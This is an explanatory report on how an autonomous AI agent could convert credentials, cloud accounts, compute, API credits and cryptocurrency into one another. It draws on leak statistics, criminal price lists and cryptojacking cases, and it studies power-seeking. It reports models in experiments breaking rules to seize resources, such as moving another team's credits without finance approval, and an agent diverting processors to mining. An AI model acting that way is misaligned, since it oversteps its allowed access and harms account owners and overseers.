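# Which resources an autonomous AI agent can most easily convert into others

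## What converting a resource means for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent may run programs, log in to services, rent a machine and spend money before it reports back. These actions use resources that the person or company operating the agent normally supplies. Some of these resources can be converted into others. Money buys computer time, for example, and computer time can produce things that sell for money. A spending cap therefore does little to limit an agent that also holds something it could trade for the same goods. Resources vary greatly in how much value is lost in such a trade and in who could stop it.

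Five kinds of resource cover most of what an agent working online is likely to hold.

| Resource | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act | The password to an email account |
| Cloud account | A customer account with a firm that rents out computers, storage and software services | The account through which a small shop runs its website |
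| Compute | Processor time, on ordinary or AI chips, that can run programs, including AI models | The hours a desktop computer spends rendering a home video |
| API credits | Prepaid or billed entitlement to use an AI model through its provider's programming interface (API) | The $20 a student loads so that a homework program can query a model |
| Cryptocurrency | Digital money that its holder controls with cryptographic keys; a stablecoin is a kind meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar | $50 of bitcoin in a phone wallet |

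The categories overlap. A credential may open a cloud account, which can be used to rent compute. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) treat acquiring any such resource as itself a security event, because it can change what the agent can do next.

### Direct use and exchange

An agent can benefit from a resource by using it or by trading it away. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs compute, which it uses directly to run its algorithms. It would also benefit from money, but only if others accept it in exchange for chess books or tutoring.

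Compute and API credits are the clearest examples of resources an agent can use directly. It can run software on a processor or send questions to a model without first finding a buyer. A credential is directly useful if it gives access to something the agent needs. Cryptocurrency has little use except for exchange and paying its own network's fees.

A resource's low resale value is weak evidence that an AI agent would have no use for it. An hour of processor time might resell for a few cents, but a program can still run on it for the full hour. A human thief who takes over a stranger's server usually has to turn it into money, and loses value in doing so. An agent that needs a server can use it directly.

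### Saleability

Where exchange is necessary, some goods are much easier to sell than others. *On the Origins of Money* (1892), by the Austrian economist Carl Menger, builds a theory of money on this observation. It argues that the price at which one can buy a good at will differs from the price at which one can sell it at will, and that the gap depends on the good. Menger was disputing the assumption that goods in a market exchange at fixed ratios. Someone who buys a coat and tries to resell it the same day in the same market will get less for it. A seller of corn or cotton in an organized market loses only a few pence on the total, while a seller of large quantities of silk loses a considerable percentage, and Menger pitied anyone who had to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings by a certain date.

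He called this quality saleableness and used it to explain how money arose. Under pure barter, people accept only what they need, so most possible trades never happen. If A wants what B has, B wants what C has, and C wants what A has, no two of them can trade. A trader in that position does better to accept something he does not want if it is easier to sell than what he brought. Others see that this works and copy it. As more people accept the most saleable goods in order to trade them again, demand for those goods rises, which makes them even more saleable. Eventually everyone accepts a few goods, historically the precious metals. Menger held that money arose this way without any law or agreement, though states later improved it by minting coins.

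Someone with money can buy nearly anything on the market immediately at a normal price, but someone with any other resource must first find a buyer, and either wait or accept less. Menger's example is a man who owns a stock of surgical instruments and is being pressed by his creditors. An agent with a login that the login's owner may cancel at any time would be in much the same position. By Menger's standard, a widely accepted stablecoin is close to money, and a password to one company's archive is closer to the Sanskrit writings, however valuable the archive may be to the company.

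### Five properties of a conversion

Convertibility is how easily a holder can turn one resource into another. An observer can measure five parts of it, at least roughly: how much value the conversion loses, how long it takes, what identity checks it involves, the most a holder can convert, and whether anyone can reverse or trace the result.

Conversion loss comes from a simple ratio:

rate = value obtained ÷ value given up

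The loss is one minus the rate. If a holder gives up $100 worth of one resource and receives $80 worth of another, the rate is 0.8 and the loss is 20%. Over several conversions the rates multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone swaps resource A for B at a rate of 0.8, B for C at 0.5, and C for D at 0.9. The original $100 becomes $80, then $40, then $36. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, a loss of 64%. (Adding the three losses would give 80%, which is too much, because each step takes its share only of what the previous step left.)

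One low rate can wipe out most of the value in a chain of conversions. If the middle rate were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the same $100 would end as $1.44, and improving the other two steps could recover little of the loss. Converting a resource and then converting it back, at a rate of 0.9 in each direction, returns 81% of the starting value. Fixed fees make the rate depend on the amount, so a $5 charge takes 5% of $100 but half of $10. A step may also fail altogether. If the final seller in the example turned away half of such customers and the goods were worthless otherwise, the expected value would drop from $36 to $18. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of agents that might one day cover their own costs, includes both fees and failures in its break-even condition. Expected revenue has to cover model use, tools, cloud services, transaction fees and the waste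 from failed attempts.

When the resource is stolen, the conversion rate is better measured against its market price, roughly what the rightful owner has to pay, than against what the thief gave up. The thief may have given up almost nothing, which would make any rate look high. The market price better reflects how much value the conversion destroys. In recorded cases of mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts, what the thief gave up and the market price are far apart. A poor rate against the market price means that the owner loses much more than the thief gains, not that the owner is protected.

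Time is the second property. Menger noted that an owner who can wait will eventually get a normal price even for an obscure good, so an owner can reduce the loss by taking longer to sell. Converting digital resources can take anywhere from seconds, for a transfer between two wallets, to weeks, for work that a client must commission, review and pay for.

An identity check is a seller's or financial firm's demand that customers prove who they are. It may require only a working email address, or it may require a passport and a live video call. Menger included political and social limits on exchange in his list of what makes goods more or less saleable, and identity checks are a modern example. They pose a particular problem for AI agents because an agent has no legal identity of its own to present. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it,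 whereas traditional banks expect a natural person. They add that money alone does not solve the problem, because an agent with a healthy balance may still run on one host, or through one account tied to somebody's identity, and whoever shuts that down can disable the agent.

A conversion can also have a ceiling, a limit on how much can be converted. Some of Menger's goods sold in practically any quantity at the going price, while others sold only in small lots. Online, the ceiling is often explicit, such as a provider's cap on how much an account may use (a quota) or the balance left on a prepaid card. A conversion with a rate of 0.95 and a ceiling of $50 can matter less than one with a rate of 0.3 and no ceiling.

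The last property is whether anyone can undo the conversion or trace it afterward. A bank can often reverse a card payment. Other conversions are traceable but irreversible. On most public cryptocurrency ledgers, for example, anyone can see a confirmed transfer between wallets, but nobody can reverse it. Reversal can also be incomplete. Zhu and Wang give the example of a refund that returns the purchase price without canceling the credential that the purchase produced, which leaves the buyer with both the money and the access.

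That case shows a limit of the rate formula. Zhu and Wang describe a task in which an agent may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. The agent makes a valid payment at the right price, but the computer it receives comes with an administrator's credential and a connection to outside networks. The rate in dollars is 1.0, yet the agent can now do much more than the purchase was meant to allow. A single number works tolerably for money, compute and API credits, which have market prices, but poorly for credentials and accounts, whose value depends on what they give access to.

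### Why an agent would seek resources

The best-known explanation for why an agent would go after resources that nobody gave it is that resources are useful for almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. For example, more compute and more money both raise the chess robot's expected number of wins, and nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

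*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the standard form of the argument, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent may keep acquiring resources even when its goal is modest. For example, an agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as acquiring those resources didn't require giving up anything that mattered to it.

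Bostrom says that the value of resources depends on what available technology can turn them into, and that agents without an easy way to acquire or convert them may often find the effort not worthwhile. An agent facing a 64% loss and a passport check has less instrumental reason to acquire or convert a resource than one facing neither.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent reach its goals. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He distinguishes a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. His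 objection has force against predictions of catastrophe, but less against the expectation that some agents will sometimes take a modest resource improperly, and Thorstad himself observes that most people pursue money to some extent.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis with a formal model. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals as a randomly generated ranking of outcomes and asks what an agent that maximizes expected utility would then tend to choose. He finds that power, on several definitions, is a convergent aim. But he also proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The same difficulty seems likely to arise with the five resources, because whether a login is worth more to an agent than a wallet depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney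 thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a real chance at near-absolute power, and an agent with a spare API key is far from having one.

An agent can also convert resources simply because it has run out of one it needs to finish a job. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this directly in *Instrumental Choices* by giving ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down for lack of budget, and the agent could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job under an account with a higher quota than its own.

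Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Models took shortcuts more often when they needed them. When the experimenters blocked the official procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often once it no longer helped with the task. In 74 of the 83 cases of rule-breaking that a closer audit supported, the agent had tried the proper route first. GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after scaling down what it safely could, so it took the credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

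Acquiring more than the task needs appears to be rarer, though the evidence comes from models that are no longer the newest. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks and looked for attempts to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the work required. After correction against human judgments, the rates ranged from zero to 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it was confused and tended to start later tasks in the queue before anyone assigned them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that rare unwanted actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal.

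Ease of conversion had a visible effect on violations even in these small experiments. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked versions of the three tasks with the most violations on the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Most of the remaining violations were in the budget task, where a transfer tool was available and the other team's credits could cover the shortfall immediately and at full value.

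## Credentials and the cloud accounts they open

In the budget task, the transfer tool would move another team's credits whether or not the finance department had approved. Many credentials similarly let the holder do more than the owner intended, and the size of that gap largely determines how much else the holder can obtain.

### What a credential carries

Anyone who presents a valid credential acts under the owner's identity, with the permissions attached to it, and often at the owner's expense. The system usually cannot verify who is presenting the credential, so a copied key works as well as the original. Some owners reduce this risk by accepting a key only from certain network addresses.

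Whether a cloud credential yields compute depends on its permissions. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022), a review of practitioners' advice, describes a leaked key to a cloud storage service that also had permission to start servers. An attacker used it to start 140 servers, which ran up a $6,000 bill overnight. If the key had only been able to read files, the attacker could have seen the files but not started any servers.

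Credential lifetimes vary just as widely. *Don't Leak Your Keys* (2023) is a study of mini-programs, small applications that run inside a larger app. An outsider who obtains one of their access tokens can use it for up to two hours, while one who obtains the master key can keep requesting new tokens. Either way, the outsider can use paid services at the developer's expense.

Two keys issued by the same company in the same format can differ enormously in what they open. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched 10 million popular websites for keys that the owners had published by mistake, and found 1,748 that still worked. These included 119 tokens for GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, which together opened 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token opened none and another opened 3,496. Thirteen could be used to administer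 an entire organization, and one gave administrator access to a company's payment services and to the code that defines all its infrastructure.

Owners don't always know how much access their credentials give. A developer of radio-transmitter firmware used by many drone and toy makers told the researchers that his exposed token could only read public code, but when he checked, it had full access. Employees can also accumulate access over the years while their companies rarely review it, according to *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*, Help Net Security's account of research by the security firm Intel 471.

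A credential may also lead to more credentials. Demir and colleagues found a key belonging to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world financial system. The key gave full control of several cloud services, including one for storing other secrets. Unlike spending money, using a key does not use it up, so a holder who finds a second key this way still has the first.

### How many leak, and how long they work

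Programmers often publish code that contains secrets such as passwords and keys. GitGuardian sells tools for finding them, and its annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million of them were for AI services, a rise of 81%. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of the code changes that people made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. According to GitGuardian, the rate for Claude Code had fallen to about the human level by December 2025.

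Most of these secrets would not open anything. GitGuardian tested 24,008 that it found in configuration files for connecting AI models to outside tools, and 8.8% worked. In a 2025 attack, a malicious program collected 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 infected machines, and GitGuardian found that at least 3,760 of them, or 11%, were still valid. Cloud credentials were much more likely to work. GitGuardian found some on code servers and in software images that companies had unintentionally left open to the internet, and 47% of those on the servers and 60% of those in the images worked.

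Leaked keys that work tend to stay valid for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% were still valid. The keys that Demir and colleagues found had been on public websites for an average of 12 months, and some for five years. That average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts, because the researchers could count only keys that still worked when they looked and so missed any that owners had canceled quickly. GitGuardian avoided most of this problem by following a fixed set of secrets from 2022.

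Warning owners about exposed keys has a limited effect. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners and then checked every day for two weeks. The number of exposed keys on the websites fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without canceling it, so anyone with an old copy could still use it. Almost six months after the first email, 660 keys still worked. Owners did better with keys to Amazon's cloud, canceling 55% of them within the two weeks.

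According to GitGuardian, a company may have copied the same key into many programs, and canceling it could make any of them stop working. Leaving the key active therefore feels safer. For the same reason, security specialists recommend credentials that expire automatically.

### What access sells for

An untested cloud login sells for about ten dollars. Nadeau's *Cloud threat report* reports that IBM's security researchers put the average price at $11.74 in 2022, $10.68 in 2023 and $10.23 in 2024. One of the researchers, Colin Connor, compared the sellers to people who collect letters from all the trash bins in a neighborhood and sell them by house number without reading them. Confirmed access to a prominent target can sell for thousands of dollars.

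More recent price lists show a similar pattern. In SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026), which a security vendor compiled from criminal marketplaces, a bundle of logins and session data stolen from one infected computer costs $5 to $50. Most offers of access to a company's network are in the low thousands of dollars, and administrator access to a large company's network or cloud reaches five or six figures. SOCRadar describes brokers who buy the cheap bundles, test the corporate logins inside and resell the ones that work at far higher prices. Only a few bundles turn out to contain something valuable enough to sell at the high price, so the brokers' overall profit is not a thousandfold.

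Average prices are particularly unreliable in this market. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price of $113,275 for corporate access in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. But Rapid7 had added two forums to the three it followed before, and very high prices on one of them pulled up the average. The average on the other was about $6,400. These are asking prices, mostly for access to company networks rather than cloud accounts, and nobody knows how many of the listings sold.

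The gap between ten dollars and several thousand fits Menger's account of saleability. A buyer who cannot tell a dead login from an administrator's will pay a price suited to the dead one. Sellers deal with this through reputation scores and through escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has confirmed the goods. Age lowers the price too. SOCRadar says that a bundle less than 48 hours old can cost several times as much as an older one, because its passwords and login sessions still work. (The keys that last for years are mostly ones that programs use to identify themselves to other programs, and these have no session to expire.)

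An agent doesn't need a buyer if it uses the credential itself, as agents have in several disclosed incidents. If the login can start servers, its value to the agent is closer to the $6,000 bill than to ten dollars.

### How often credentials are the way in

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) contains two sets of figures for the second half of 2025 that appear to conflict on how much credentials matter.

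| | Google Cloud sample | Mandiant sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | A subset of intrusions into customers' systems on Google Cloud | Incidents that Google's security firm Mandiant handled in systems that organizations run on major cloud and online-software platforms |
| Software flaws | 44.5% | 2% |
| Credentials or identity | 27.2% (weak or missing credentials) | 83% (any compromise of identity) |
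| Misconfiguration | 21.0% | 7% |

Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. The Google Cloud figure covers weak credentials, such as guessable passwords, and systems with no password. Mandiant's 83% includes phishing by telephone or email (31%, including a few other cases), abuse of a supplier's trusted access (21%), stolen credentials (21%), disloyal insiders (7%) and tampered software packages (3%). If a criminal telephones a help desk and persuades the staff to reset an employee's password, the attack counts toward the 83% even if the original password was strong.

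The victims probably differ as well. Companies usually call in Mandiant after a serious breach, and in 73% of its cloud cases the intruders were after data. Only 5% involved hijacked cloud resources, which the intruders used for further attacks such as hosting phishing pages. The Google Cloud sample includes people who scan the internet for unpatched software to mine cryptocurrency, and some were installing miners about 48 hours after one major flaw was disclosed. The Google Cloud sample is probably the better guide to how outsiders get hold of other people's compute.

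Google Cloud also reports a large change during 2025. Weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% of cases in the first half to 27.2% in the second, while software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google suggests that its stronger default protections pushed attackers toward other routes. That may be right, but the samples look small. Google doesn't give the number of cases, though its percentages match whole numbers out of 34 in the first half and 81 in the second, which would make the 2.9% a single case. The two halves also may not have used the same categories, because Google uses 2.9% as the earlier figure for one kind of software flaw alone as well.

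Both sets of figures record only how intruders first got in. An intruder who starts with a software flaw or a tampered package may soon be using credentials. In one case Google Cloud describes, attackers used a language model to help search a developer's machine for credentials, and within 72 hours they had full control of the company's cloud. In another, attackers entered a company's systems in late 2025 with cloud keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach at a password-management provider.

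*Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (Coker, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Darktrace that attackers continued to move away from malicious software and software flaws and toward compromised identities in the first half of 2026. They also extended their attacks from account passwords to cloud permissions and the identities that programs use. Darktrace draws on its own customers and gives no breakdown comparable to Google's, so its finding does not show that the trend on Google Cloud has reversed. Theft has also become faster in at least one case. *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot in the second quarter of the year.

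### How an account becomes compute

A cloud account lets its holder use compute on credit. Most large providers let a customer start a server within minutes and bill for its running time at the end of the month. This suits ordinary customers, whose needs change from day to day. It also allowed Charles Parks to mine cryptocurrency on cloud accounts and leave the bills unpaid, a fraud to which he pleaded guilty in 2024.

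Providers limit their losses with quotas. A new account can typically run only a few servers at once, and often none with the most powerful AI chips. A customer who needs more must ask, and the provider may consider the account's payment history and the stated purpose before agreeing. The quota therefore limits how much computing an agent can get from an account. Because a good record can raise the quota, an established account can be worth much more than a new one, even if neither has any money in it.

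Criminal sellers seem to price cloud accounts by the credit and quota that come with them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a website that sells ready-made accounts in three price tiers, which appear to follow this pattern. The site's operators claim to have sold more than 2,500 accounts, but outsiders cannot check that number.

Providers can intervene at several points between sign-up and payment.

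| Point | Typical check | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Confirmation of an email address or phone number, bot filters, a valid payment card | Automated sign-ups in bulk |
| Claiming a free trial | A limit of one per customer, a small credit, an expiry date | Repeated claims that share a card or other details |
| Requesting a higher quota | Review of payment history and stated purpose | New customers who ask for a lot at once |
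| Running servers | Spending alerts, detection of unusual activity | Sudden jumps in use |
| Paying the bill | A charge to the card on file | Customers who cannot or will not pay |

The checks in the first three rows apply to the customer, and a stolen credential belongs to a customer who has already passed them. The remaining check is monitoring, which has to be quick. In the case of the 140 servers, a monthly bill would have arrived weeks after the damage. Providers also search for leaked keys, and Demir and colleagues note that some automatically disable the keys they find in public or warn the owners. This may partly explain why exposed cloud keys disappeared sooner than most others in their data.

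### Free trials

Providers offer strangers free trials with compute or API credits, hoping some will become paying customers. They lose little on each one, so abuse is profitable only in bulk.

*Free tokens for sale*, from the login software company Okta, documents more than half a dozen services that advertise cheap access to AI models on criminal forums and messaging platforms. One service advertises that it relies on sign-up bonuses, such as a $100 credit from a large cloud provider. Other sellers exploit cloud companies' discounts for start-ups, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Their customers pay in cryptocurrency and may not realize that the purchase breaks the AI provider's terms of service.

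The resellers offer discounts of 70% to 90%, according to OffSeq's *How fake signups drive AI fraud*, a summary of the Okta research. At those prices, a $100 credit brings in $10 to $30 before the reseller's other expenses. The conversion loses most of the credit's value, and is worthwhile only because the credit cost the reseller almost nothing. The same research recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for AI video services, but the summary does not give the number that succeeded.

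Okta advises companies facing such attempts to filter out bots, limit the rate of sign-ups and require more CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be hard for software) when a sign-up looks risky. These measures also irritate real customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Customer Signups Are Now Fraudulent* reports that nearly a quarter of users always or often abandon online purchases because of trouble signing up or logging in, and that the most common complaint was long forms. A provider that checks every trial customer thoroughly may lose more in sales than it saves in free credits, so some abuse is likely to continue even when the provider knows about it.

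### Should cloud companies verify their customers?

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for American firms that rent out computing infrastructure and for their foreign resellers. Each firm would need a written program for verifying its customers' identities, similar to the ones banks maintain, according to the National Law Review. It would also have to report foreign customers it knew were training large AI models that could assist in cyberattacks.

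The proposal's definition of a covered service also includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", as Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) points out. Covering free trials would have closed off one way to get compute with little more than an email address, but it would also have required providers to verify people who only wanted to try a server for an afternoon.

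The rule has not taken effect. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it was based on a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and parts of the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The public comment period closed in April 2024, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article by a vendor of identity checks, still treats the final rule as pending. Providers would have a year to comply after BIS published it.

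Meanwhile BIS has regulated a narrower group of customers. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These companies or their parents are headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. The rule gives data centers a reason to find out who is behind a very large order, but it does not require them to identify an ordinary customer who rents a few servers, the scale at which most free-trial abuse happens.

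The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the 2024 proposal's definition of a covered service had no coherent scope, that the proposal gave too little detail about what an acceptable identity program would contain, and that it ignored how little access some providers have to customer information. The group wanted the government to first promote the industry's own anti-abuse programs. These objections are partly about cost, because a company that does not know which of its products the rule covers, or how much checking is enough, has to prepare for the most expensive interpretation. A small provider has fewer customers over whom to spread that expense.

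Privacy is the other main objection. Identity programs would leave many more companies holding personal records that thieves could steal, sometimes including scans of passports and driver's licenses. SOCRadar finds that such scans already sell for $30 to $60 and that buyers use them to get past identity checks, so a leak at one provider could weaken the checks at others. Some people, such as journalists and dissidents whose governments might obtain the records, also have good reasons to rent servers anonymously.

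Even an imperfect check would still raise the cost of each account. If a reseller earns at most $30 from a free credit and has to buy a $30 document to claim it, little or no profit remains unless the same document works many times. The check would do less to deter someone with larger aims, for whom $60 is a minor expense.

Identity rules would do much less to prevent the use of stolen credentials. Darktrace's researchers wrote that attackers increasingly don't need to bypass trust controls because ["they inherit them"]. The account belongs to a real customer with a real name and a good payment record. An AI agent cannot present a passport, but it does not need one to use a key that a verified customer has left exposed. Identity checks also would not detect an agent that exceeds its instructions inside its operator's account, since the operator is the customer the provider verified.

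## Turning computing power into cryptocurrency

Someone who controls a server, whether legitimately or with a stolen key, can turn its processor time into money without finding a customer. The usual way is mining, in which computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to a cryptocurrency's ledger and the winner receives newly issued coins. An experimental AI agent called ROME diverted processors to mining during its training.

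Miners compete by trial and error, as *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (Saad, Khormali and Mohaisen, 2018) explains for Bitcoin. A miner combines a batch of transactions, called a block, with a trial number and runs both through a hash function, whose result nobody can predict without computing it. If the result falls below a target, the miner wins. If not, the miner tries another number. A miner can improve the odds only by making more guesses, so a computer with twice the hashrate (the number of guesses per second) wins twice as often on average.

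Bitcoin's software adjusts the target about every two weeks so that a new block keeps arriving roughly every ten minutes. Adding computers to the network therefore doesn't produce more coins in the long run. It only changes who gets them. Leaving aside transaction fees, a miner can expect:

revenue per day = (miner's hashrate ÷ network's hashrate) × coins issued per day × price per coin

CoinCalculators' *Crypto Mining Profit Calculator* uses the same formula and then subtracts the cost of electricity. One example is Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in April 2026 that people mine mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which also run most AI models. An undated snapshot in MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* shows a new block every 194 seconds, 2,650 coins per block and a price of $0.56 per coin. That makes about 1.18 million coins a day, worth $661,000. A high-end gaming card with a hashrate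 of 300 trillion per second, about one 97,000th of the network's total, would earn an average of $6.80 a day. MiningBoard lists $6.91 for the best card.

*A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari et al., 2018) cites an estimate that a desktop computer mining alone would need 425 years on average to win a single Bitcoin block. Small miners therefore join pools, which divide the reward for each block among members according to the work they did. Pools give miners small, regular payments instead of rare, large ones, but don't raise their expected revenue.

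Mining converts computing power into cryptocurrency quickly, and the network accepts work from anyone in any amount. Identity checks come before mining, when someone opens a cloud account, or afterward, when someone exchanges the coins for dollars. The main weakness of mining is its low return on the computing power used.

### Why rented machines earn so little

At first, people could mine Bitcoin on a home computer. According to Eskandari and colleagues, the first block mined on a GPU dates from July 2010, and by mid-2012 companies were selling chips that only mined Bitcoin. Those chips came to dominate mining once manufacturers began delivering them about a year later.

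Specialized chips reduce what other miners earn because the total payout is fixed. Miners keep adding machines as long as it is profitable, and each new machine reduces the others' share. They stop roughly when a guess earns only what the most efficient miners spend to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialized machine makes 1,000 guesses for a cent and a rented server makes one guess for the same money. Competition pushes revenue down to about a cent per 1,000 guesses, so the server earns about a thousandth of its rent.

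Some cryptocurrencies try to limit the advantage of specialized mining chips. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) describes the puzzle that Monero used at the time, which required constant reading and writing in two megabytes of memory. An ordinary processor can keep that much in its fastest memory, so specialized chips had less of an advantage. Monero also hides who is paying whom. Both features appeal to people mining on stolen cloud servers, most of which have no GPU. But even without specialized competitors, a cloud customer who pays the list price is at a disadvantage, because that price covers the provider's buildings, staff and profit, while a hobbyist at home pays for a computer and electricity.

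Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, used to be the best option for people with GPUs. In September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, in which people put up coins as a deposit for the right to add blocks, so computing power no longer earns anything there. According to CoinCalculators' *RTX 4090 Mining Calculator*, GPUs lost their largest mining market overnight. Their owners moved to smaller cryptocurrencies, where many more machines were now competing for the same payout. *GPU Mining Profitability*, a post on the blog of the GPU rental marketplace Clore.ai, reports that the RTX 3090, a popular gaming card, earned $8 to $12 a day before the switch and that profits then collapsed. Clore.ai has an interest in persuading GPU owners to rent out their cards, but the formula predicts the same thing.

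### The Parks case

The two best-documented thefts of cloud computing for mining both took place before Ethereum's switch. Charles Parks, the cloud customer who left his bills unpaid, converted at a far better rate than the other thief. According to *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024), he opened numerous accounts under various names and companies between January and August 2021. He persuaded the providers to give him more computing than a new customer would normally get and to let him pay later. He told one of them that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but there were no students. He used more than $3.5 million in services from two providers to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin, Monero and other coins, or about 28 cents of cryptocurrency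 per dollar of computing.

Parks still had to convert the coins into dollars. He moved them through cryptocurrency exchanges, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital tokens, often linked to artwork), an online payment company and ordinary bank accounts. He also arranged his transfers to avoid the reports that US law requires for certain transactions. Prosecutors said he wanted to disguise the audit trail, but they connected the money to a Mercedes-Benz, jewelry and first-class hotel rooms. They did not explain in their announcements how they traced it, but Parks had not made himself hard to find. He had registered accounts with email addresses belonging to his own companies, including MultiMillionaire LLC, and in 2022 he boasted on YouTube about his "really nice crypto script".

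In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, the same office reported in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes. The court had not yet decided how much he owed the providers.

### TeamTNT

*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), written for the security company Sysdig, examines TeamTNT, a group that may be a single person. Since 2019, TeamTNT had been breaking into poorly secured servers and using them to mine Monero. Sysdig found ten of its wallets and linked about 40 Monero coins to it, worth roughly $8,100 at prices around April 2022.

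Sysdig estimated the cost without having the victims' bills, by testing different kinds of servers rented from Amazon. It found that mining one coin took about $11,000 of server time in the median case, and put the total for 40 coins at $430,000. The group received $1 for every $53 added to a victim's bill.

Parks's rate was about 15 times as high as TeamTNT's, partly because he could still mine Ether and did so in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high. TeamTNT mined Monero, mostly on servers without GPUs, and Sysdig valued the coins at 2022 prices. The two bills also cover different things. The prosecutors' $3.5 million is for the services Parks obtained, possibly including storage and idle servers, while Sysdig's figure is only for servers that were mining.

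Sysdig probably missed some of TeamTNT's wallets, but that does not explain the gap between the group's proceeds and its victims' costs. Sysdig calculated those costs from the number of coins, so finding another 40 coins would have doubled both and left their ratio unchanged.

### What the ratio measures

Both ratios use list prices, which makes them good measures of waste. For TeamTNT's victims they are also good measures of harm, because the owner of a hijacked account owes the whole bill unless the provider forgives it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* lists other harm that cloud bills leave out, such as slower service for the victim's own customers. Parks's providers may have lost less than the $3.5 million, because some of the servers might otherwise have been idle.

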